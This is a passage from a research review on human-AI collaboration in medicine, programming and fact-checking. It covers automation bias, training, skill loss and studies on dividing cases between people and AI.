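The newest of these trials suggests that trained physicians still had room to improve. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained to use AI optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the scores and traffic lights from the ratings of three other AI models. This second group scored 7.6 points higher than the first (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

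Agarwal's radiologists had also seen general accuracy figures, with little apparent benefit, so the warnings about particular cases probably produced most of the gain. Such warnings are closer to a second opinion than to training, and nothing suggests that the physicians would keep the gain once the lights were removed. The lights may also work less well in practice, because three other models can easily avoid an error that a researcher has planted but may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself.

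Medical schools have begun to teach this material earlier. In the pilot study *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Their accuracy improved with the chatbot, but every student heard the lecture, so the lecture may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

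### Learning from experience with the tool

People may also learn to weigh advice simply by using it for a long time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year.

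The drop in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% could reflect learning or growing deference to the AI. If 90% of the AI's flags were correct, radiologists who rejected 12% of them would be overruling it about as often as it was wrong, and rejecting 30% would mean dismissing many real clots. If only 70% were correct, the radiologists were closer to the right rate when they started. Mortality did not change, but few patients die because of one misread scan, so mortality might not reflect a real gain or loss.

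Experience did not lead all radiologists to the same habits either. Some rejected half of the AI's flags, and others accepted nearly all of them. Unless they saw very different patients, at least one group was relying on the AI too much or too little. Hospital records can't show which group it was if they record only whether a doctor agreed with the AI. Someone has to find out which flags were right and tell the doctors.

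### Learning the work itself

Training would help little if people could no longer judge the AI's work. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, measures expertise by how well people perform after the AI is gone, not by how well they perform with it. By that standard, people may learn very little from finishing a task with AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library they had never used, for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the complete answer. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

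Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that programmers who had AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those who did not averaged 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

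That result is worrying for supervision, because a person who checks an AI's code has to find errors. These programmers had no knowledge of Trio to lose, so this is not deskilling.

The researchers then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by what they had asked for.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
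| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. This is a good reason to test a course that teaches beginners to ask questions before they ask for code, but the study did not test such a course. The groups were tiny, and because participants chose how to use the AI, those who delegated everything may have been less curious or less able to begin with.

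The setting may also have encouraged delegation. The researchers told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a fixed $150, whereas an employer could ask a new programmer to spend an afternoon understanding the library. Because the quiz came straight after the tasks, it did not measure how much either group remembered a month later.

Other evidence links learning to engagement. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people who relied heavily on AI did well at the task even with little engagement. Once the AI was taken away, those who had combined its help with sustained engagement did substantially better. Here too, participants seem to have chosen how much to engage.

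Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, but they studied training informed by AI, not training in how to use it. At a financial company's call centre, a trainer met each agent about every two weeks for 30 to 60 minutes. The trainer originally prepared by choosing three calls to review from the roughly 200 that the agent handled in a month. In 2023 the company began giving trainers an AI analysis of every call, covering its topic, its pauses and the agent's way of speaking. The trainers decided what to pass on, and the agents never had direct access to the analysis.

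The average call became about 60 seconds shorter, a 9% drop in the researchers' preferred estimate. Newer agents improved by 17% and longer-serving ones by 7%. Much of the gain came from agents keeping customers on hold for less time while looking for answers. Customer satisfaction did not fall. Fouarge and colleagues note that the gain is about as large as in a well-known study of another firm, where an AI gave agents suggestions as they worked.

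In this case the agents had no AI helping them during calls, so they themselves had improved. The evidence is weaker than that from a randomized trial. The company introduced the system team by team, and there were only five teams, so anything else that changed in one team that summer could look like an effect of the training. Many agents in the comparison group were veterans who no longer took the standard training, although the result held when the researchers left them out. The study is fairly good evidence that frequent feedback on a person's own work improves it, but it doesn't show whether people can learn to weigh an AI's advice.

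### Practice without AI

An employer worried about deskilling could switch the AI off from time to time to keep people in practice, much as regulators encourage airline pilots to fly by hand. None of the trials described so far compared scheduled breaks from AI with continuous use.

The closest evidence comes from unplanned breaks in AI use. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of call-centre workers who had been using an AI assistant. During outages, they still worked faster than before they started using it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. This is reassuring about customer service, but outages are short, and the study does not show whether the breaks themselves helped the workers.

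The Polish colonoscopy study gives a reason to doubt that doing some work without AI preserves people's skills. After the clinics introduced AI, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it. If AI caused the decline in their performance on those examinations, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

Employers may also find it hard to enforce breaks from AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after explicit warnings, so the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

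Breaks also have a drawback when the AI is useful. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. A programme that turned the AI off for a tenth of its screenings might therefore find about 14 fewer cancers per 100,000 women, and it would need more radiologists on those days. Practice on old mammograms would avoid this drawback. Radiologists would also learn immediately which cancers they had missed, whereas in ordinary work they may not find out for a year or more, if at all.

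Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning some clinics to an hour of such practice each week and comparing how well radiologists at all the clinics read images alone at the start and a year later. Including clinics that spend the hour on AI-assisted cases would show whether any benefit comes from working without AI or just from practicing with answers.

### Content, length and feedback

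Feedback has the best evidence behind it, but mainly for learning the job. The evidence that it helps people weigh AI advice is weaker, because the better results Berger and colleagues found with feedback could be due to chance. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had feedback on 12 practice applications and still overruled good advice, but 12 may be too few. An AI that is right 85% of the time makes only about two errors in 12 cases, which is hardly enough to learn what its errors look like.

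A trainer could add more errors to the practice cases, as the Pakistani trials did. But people who practise with an AI that is wrong half the time may reasonably learn to distrust it, and then ignore good advice from one that is wrong one time in twenty. A course would have to tell them the true error rate or include enough ordinary cases for them to learn it.

None of these trials compared a short course with a long one, so we don't know whether the Pakistani physicians needed all 20 hours of training or whether two would have helped as much. Any recommendation for a longer course will remain untested until a trial randomizes the number of hours.

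The content of the training matters at least as much. Lessons in prompting teach people to get more out of a tool, but the consultants' results suggest that they should not be the only training when the tool is sometimes badly wrong. Lessons on where an AI fails are a sensible precaution, but trials so far have not shown that they improve decisions. Such lessons also go out of date. A consultant who learned in 2023 which business problems GPT-4 got wrong would now be wary of many that current models solve easily. The ability to check an answer against the evidence should last longer, since it depends more on knowing the work than on knowing the model.

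## Whether redesigning the division of work helps

An employer can also change the work without retraining its staff. It can let the AI decide some cases alone, change what the AI shows people about the others, or ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice.

### Dividing the cases

There are far more ways to divide cases than anyone could test one by one. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a shortcut. (Agarwal and Moehring also ran the radiology experiment.) They show people the AI's probability on many cases and record how often people are right at each level. They write V(x) for the share of cases that people get right when the AI gives a probability of x. The AI must be calibrated, meaning that 80% of the statements it rates at 80% are true. Someone who simply followed it would then be right with probability x or 1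 − x, whichever is larger. So the AI should decide a case by itself if

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and a person should decide it otherwise.

In an invented example, an AI checks 100 statements and gives each one of three probabilities of being true.

| AI's probability | Statements | Correct if the AI decides | Correct if people decide, seeing the AI's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 35 |
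| 80% | 40 | 32 | 30 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 78 |

If people decide only the statements in the 50% row, 83 answers are correct, more than either total. This helps because these people sometimes overrule the AI when it is nearly sure. Perfect reasoners would do at least as well as the AI in every row, so automation could save them time but not improve their accuracy.

The firm can use the same data to decide whether people should see the AI's probability on the cases they decide. Suppose the AI rates ten of the 20 uncertain statements at 40% and the other ten at 60%. If the firm hides those figures and says only that about half of the 20 are true, people should do as well as they do on statements marked 50%. The firm should show the figures if people do better, on average, at 40% and 60% than at 50%, and hide them if people do worse. They could do worse if a more confident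 figure made them stop checking.

All of this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. The assumption fails if the wording matters, or if cases easy for the AI are also easy for people. It also tends to fail when people and the AI rely on the same evidence.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the method on statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. Participants were US adults from an online panel and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that grew with their accuracy. They saw the right answer after every statement.

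In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability. The researchers used these answers to estimate V(x) and forecast how other arrangements would perform. In September they tested five arrangements on about 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each. The table also includes the accuracy of the AI alone for comparison.

| Arrangement | Forecast accuracy | Measured accuracy | Seconds of human time per statement |
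|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% | 0 |
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything, with only three levels of AI probability | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
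| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |

The AI's help raised people's accuracy by about 3.5 points, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone. Selective automation was more accurate than either and took less than half as much human time. In the best arrangement, the AI decided statements it rated below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's probability for those remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

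The forecasts were accurate to within about 1.6 points. People working without the AI did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for them. This mildly violates the method's main assumption, but it did not change which arrangement was best.

People put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it 100% likely to be true than when it rated it 50% likely. But the reduced effort hardly affected the quality of their own evidence, except on the rare statements that the AI rated as very likely false.

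Overconfidence reduced the fact-checkers' accuracy more than neglect of the AI did. Of the statements that participants in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, judged their own evidence about right but gave the AI too little weight. Training people to trust the AI more might therefore help radiologists but do little for these fact-checkers.

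The tiny benefit of assistance partly reflects the task. The researchers also built a formula that combined the AI's probability with each participant's answer as accurately as the data allowed. It reached only 75.3%, so even perfect use of both would have improved on the AI alone by about two points, and selective automation had already achieved most of that gain. The AI also gave people only a number. It did not point to a doubtful date or show a source, so the experiment is weak evidence about tools that do.

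### Dividing X-rays between radiologists and the AI

Agarwal and colleagues used the data from their radiology experiment to ask who should read each X-ray: a radiologist alone, a radiologist with the AI's prediction, or the AI alone. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed case. They varied the dollar value of avoiding a missed case, focusing on airspace opacity.

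If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case, because a radiologist's time costs more than the mistakes it would prevent. As the cost of a missed case rises, radiologists should take on more cases, up to about 51%, and read most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate division would result in fewer costly errors than unaided radiologists make, and would save almost half of what the radiologists cost.

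Assisted radiologists do so badly in this comparison because the AI's advice helps them when the AI rates disease as very unlikely, and in those cases the AI does even better alone. When the AI is uncertain, adding a radiologist improves on the AI alone, but the radiologist does better without seeing its advice.

The results would change if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. Radiologists with AI assistance would then take most cases once a missed case was costly enough. Even at $10,000 per missed case, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would reach the same decision and spending the $10 would change nothing. The argument for having people and the AI work separately therefore depends on people making mistakes that training or a better display might one day correct.

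The exact percentages may not hold in practice. The researchers calculated them from existing readings and, unlike the fact-checking researchers, did not test the division of work on new cases. They also considered one condition at a time. A hospital that lets the AI rule out an opacity still needs someone to check the same image for a collapsed lung, so the radiologist may save little time. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew the AI had already removed the clear cases.

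Showing people the AI's opinion on the cases they decide made almost no difference for fact-checkers in one study but usually did harm for radiologists in the other. A likely reason is that fact-checkers and GPT-4o had largely separate evidence. When true and false statements were analyzed separately, the correlation between their judgments was only 0.13 to 0.20. CheXpert's predictions, however, are based on the same image the radiologist reads, and counting evidence twice does the most damage when the evidence is shared like this. A hospital should therefore be more cautious than a newspaper about showing the AI's opinion.

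### AI that adds what people lack

If the problem is that the AI and its users rely on the same evidence, a developer could train the AI on evidence the users lack, as Moehring suggested to Krass in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025).

The formulas by Amin and colleagues show how large the benefit could be. In the earlier example, a person working alone has an average squared error of 0.500. An AI with a precision of 1.5 that shares 60% of its clues with the person has an error of 0.400 alone, and the person using it has an error of 0.433. A weaker AI, with a precision of 0.8 and no clues in common with the person, has an error of 0.556 alone, which is worse than the person's. But the person using it has an error of 0.357, lower than any error in the first arrangement. The person treats the two estimates as independent in both cases, which is correct only with the second AI.

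Developers would find this harder than the arithmetic suggests, because they would have to know what users already take in, and that varies from one radiologist to the next. The most useful separate evidence is often in patients' records, which privacy law makes difficult to collect for training. The weaker AI is also a poor substitute when no person is available, so a hospital that wanted to automate its night shift would need a different system. Neither of Moehring's experiments tested his suggestion by comparing an AI built this way with an ordinary one.

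### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cheaper change is to make people record their own answer before they see the AI's. This forces them to examine the case and makes any disagreement obvious. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and co-authors tested this design and two others, in which people had to wait for the advice or ask for it, with 199 participants who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Together, the three designs made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong suggestions than displays that immediately showed the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from the AI's mistakes, so a firm's staff may resist them.

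Later results are less encouraging. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic cases. Some saw the AI's opinion first, and others gave their own first. In both versions, the AI then summarized where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, and commented on each view. This is close to the conversation between colleagues that Autor and Manyika want such tools to support.

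| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who decided before seeing the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

Both versions clearly beat conventional resources. The three-point difference between them could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that deciding first helped. Neither version did better than the AI alone.

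These results can be consistent with Buçinca's. Committing to an answer makes people more likely to resist advice, which helps when the advice is wrong but leads to mistakes when it is right. An AI that scores 90% is usually right, so clinicians had little to gain from resisting it more. Researchers would have to report separately on the cases the AI got wrong to find out whether the design protects people from bad advice.

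The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues contains a similar test, though it had a different purpose. In one design, radiologists judged every patient before they saw the AI's predictions, and the AI still did not help on average. Writing down an answer first does not stop people from underweighting the AI or counting the image twice. Deciding first seems better suited to people like the nursing students, who followed misleading predictions too readily.

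### Joint Activity Testing

Each of these designs helps some people and not others, so an organisation has to test a design on its own staff. The engineers who ran the nursing experiment developed Joint Activity Testing for this purpose, and Ohio State University offers it for licensing (*Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*). The method measures how people and a machine perform together as the work gets harder, and is meant to reveal brittleness, a sudden collapse in performance under difficult conditions.

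The testers collect realistic cases, from routine to very hard, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it misleads. Staff work through the cases with and without each version of the tool, and the testers report performance separately for each kind of case. In AI Frontiers, the engineers add that fixing each failure they find is not enough, because no set of tests can cover every situation and a fix can create new faults. They want to test whether people can notice and recover from an error that nobody foresaw.

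Joint Activity Testing sorts cases by whether the AI is right, which covers a gap in the method of Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, which sorts them by how confident the AI is. At a stated probability of 95%, the AI is wrong in one case out of 20, and V(x) combines that case with the 19 correct ones. Joint Activity Testing also needs fewer cases. If one prediction in 20 is misleading, a nurse would have to read about 40 ordinary cases to see two misleading predictions, but a tester can include two in a set of ten.

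But the method can't show how often the failures will occur, so an organisation also needs ordinary cases in their usual proportions before it can decide whether the tool does more good than harm.

The engineers acknowledge that their tests are slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone, and take expertise to plan and analyse. They give no prices, but the nursing experiment, in which 462 people each read ten cases, suggests the scale. A hospital looking only for large failures would need fewer people. The engineers are developing software and a simpler guide so that others can run the tests early, while a system is still cheap to change.

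CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing* (2021), a note from the Ohio State laboratory that developed the method, reports that the laboratory's staff had applied it in four fields by 2021. The engineers say that every test revealed serious weaknesses in systems that had looked impressive alone, and that clients used the results to accept, reject or invest further in those systems. That is a good reason to run such tests, but it doesn't establish that the clients made better decisions afterwards. Establishing that would require following organisations that used the method and others that did not.

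### The successes that Autor and Manyika cite

Autor and Manyika cite two medical studies as early evidence that designing for collaboration works. Neither study tested a doctor using an AI, but both are relevant to how to divide the work.

Zöller and colleagues used a formula to combine doctors' diagnoses of 2,133 cases with those of five AI models. The doctors never saw the models' diagnoses. The formula scored each diagnosis as 1 divided by its place on its source's list, multiplied by a weight for how accurate that source had been on other cases.

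Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, while a model with 1.5 times the doctor's weight lists the clot first and heart failure second. Pneumonia scores 1, the clot scores 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and heart failure scores 0.75, so the formula chooses the clot over the doctor's first choice.

Autor and Manyika write that pairs of doctors and AI were correct on roughly 85% more cases than doctors working alone. But the 85% in the paper is the share of physicians whom the five models together outperformed, with no physician involved.

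Pooling doctors' and models' diagnoses is still a promising way to divide the work. Doctors and models seldom made the same wrong diagnosis, so the correct one tended to get the most support when their answers were combined. Nobody has to weigh anyone else's advice, so overconfidence and double counting can't distort the result in the usual way. Zöller and colleagues also suggest a version that takes less of doctors' time, in which a second doctor sees the case only if the first doctor and the AI disagree.

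The gain may be smaller in a clinic. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over everyday ones, and the researchers regard the improvement they found as an upper limit. The study used older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and newer ones would leave fewer mistakes for doctors to correct. Doctors who knew that a formula would discount their opinion might also exaggerate it.

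The AMIE study by Tu and colleagues, which involved 20 primary care doctors and 159 simulated consultations, did not examine the system's use as an assistant. So Autor and Manyika's claim that AMIE draws its user into solving the problem is a hope for the system, not a result of the trial.

In a more relevant side experiment, the study's researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and asked for its diagnoses. It did about as well as it had with its own interviews, and better than the doctors had. The doctors had asked good enough questions but drew worse conclusions from the answers. This suggests dividing a consultation by stage, with a person talking to the patient and an AI proposing diagnoses.

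A clinic has since tried the reverse in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). AMIE interviewed patients by chat before an urgent care visit, and the doctor could read the conversation beforehand. Doctors returned 44 surveys about visits where they had had a chance to read it. They called the preparation helpful in 75% of the surveys, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The surveys record opinions, and METR's programmers were also confident that AI had helped them. They can't show whether the changes in what doctors did were improvements.

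*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) tested doctors who did use a model's help. Specialists rated lists of possible diagnoses without knowing who or what had produced them, and gave the highest ratings to the model alone and to the clinicians it assisted. This is better evidence that an AI can help a doctor than either of Autor and Manyika's examples, but the model also did well without a doctor.

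### The case for automating instead

If selective automation does as well as collaboration, and AI keeps improving, the need to design for collaboration is open to question. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in the trial of 50 physicians who gained almost nothing from a chatbot, the chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it. A hospital that wanted only the highest score on those cases would have used the chatbot alone.

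Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used their fact-checking data to forecast what happens as the AI improves. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and assumed that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's.

| | AI decides everything | People decide everything, with the AI's probability | Best division | Share of statements left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
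| GPT-4o, no web access | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but they would add less than half a percentage point to the AI's accuracy. The newer model may be more accurate than the table shows. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent mistakes and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that share is typical, the model's true error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%.

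Defenders of collaboration reply that people have contextual information. The radiologists were more accurate when they saw the patient's history, but a hospital can also give that history to the machine. The fact-checkers had a similar advantage over GPT-4o because they could search the web and it could not. The forecasts suggest that a better model would erase most of that advantage without web access, and would be more accurate still with it. AMIE can also interview the patient. The defenders' argument is strongest for facts that never reach a computer, such as how a patient looks or what a relative says in the corridor. Even then, the doctor could supply those facts without making the final decision.

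Another reply is that people guard against rare failures. Under selective automation, nobody checks the cases in which the AI is confident but wrong. In the example at the start of this section, the AI made two such errors among the 40 statements it rated at 95%. People who saw the AI's probability made five errors on the same statements. Suppose they caught one of the AI's two errors but wrongly overruled it four times. Their involvement would be worthwhile only if the error they caught would have done more harm than the four they added. This is plausible when the caught error is a missed tumour and the added errors are needless scans, but not when all errors are about equally harmful.

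The reply also depends on people noticing the failure, and the nurses often did not. A spot check may be better at catching errors that become more common, for instance after a hospital buys a new scanner. If the AI decides 10,000 cases a year and is wrong in 5% of them, experts who re-examine a random 200 should find about ten errors. If the error rate doubles, they should find about 20, an increase they would usually notice. They would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases. A person reviewing every case might catch it, but only if the fault looks odd to someone who has seen thousands of correct answers.

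With selective automation, people get less practice as the AI takes more cases, and the cases left to them are unusually difficult. Working on hard cases without advice might help experienced staff keep their skills, but beginners would lose the easy cases they learn from. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure either effect. In an aircraft, where a crew may have to take over within seconds, the loss of practice could matter more than a percentage-point gain in accuracy.

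The last common reply is that a person should have to answer for a decision that harms someone. Regulators already lean this way. Agarwal and colleagues note that AI tools approved for clinical decisions in the United States usually support a doctor rather than act alone, and the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight. But in AI Frontiers, the engineers who developed Joint Activity Testing object that the law does not address how AI changes the judgment of the people meant to oversee it. A doctor who signs off on answers she has no good way to check can take the blame without making the patient any safer. The hospital could instead be accountable as an institution for its automated decisions, as a manufacturer is for its lifts.

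In the forecast for the newest model, requiring a person to decide every case would lower accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%, which means 34 more errors in every 1,000 statements. A society may reasonably accept those extra errors in a criminal court but not in a screening clinic.

Where the law does require a human decision, though, good design becomes more important as AI improves. People in the fact-checking experiment were right 68.9% of the time without advice and 72.3% of the time when they saw GPT-4o's probability. With the newest model, the forecast for people is 83.0%, still 3.4 points below the model's own accuracy. A better display, better training or a different kind of advice might close that gap.

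Much professional work also can't be sorted into cases with a yes-or-no answer. A teacher planning a term or an engineer choosing a design makes many connected choices, so there is no single probability for deciding when to leave the work to the person. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their findings about X-rays extend to generative AI. They also point out that an AI can replace a radiologist in reading one kind of image and still make the radiologist more productive, because the job includes many other tasks.
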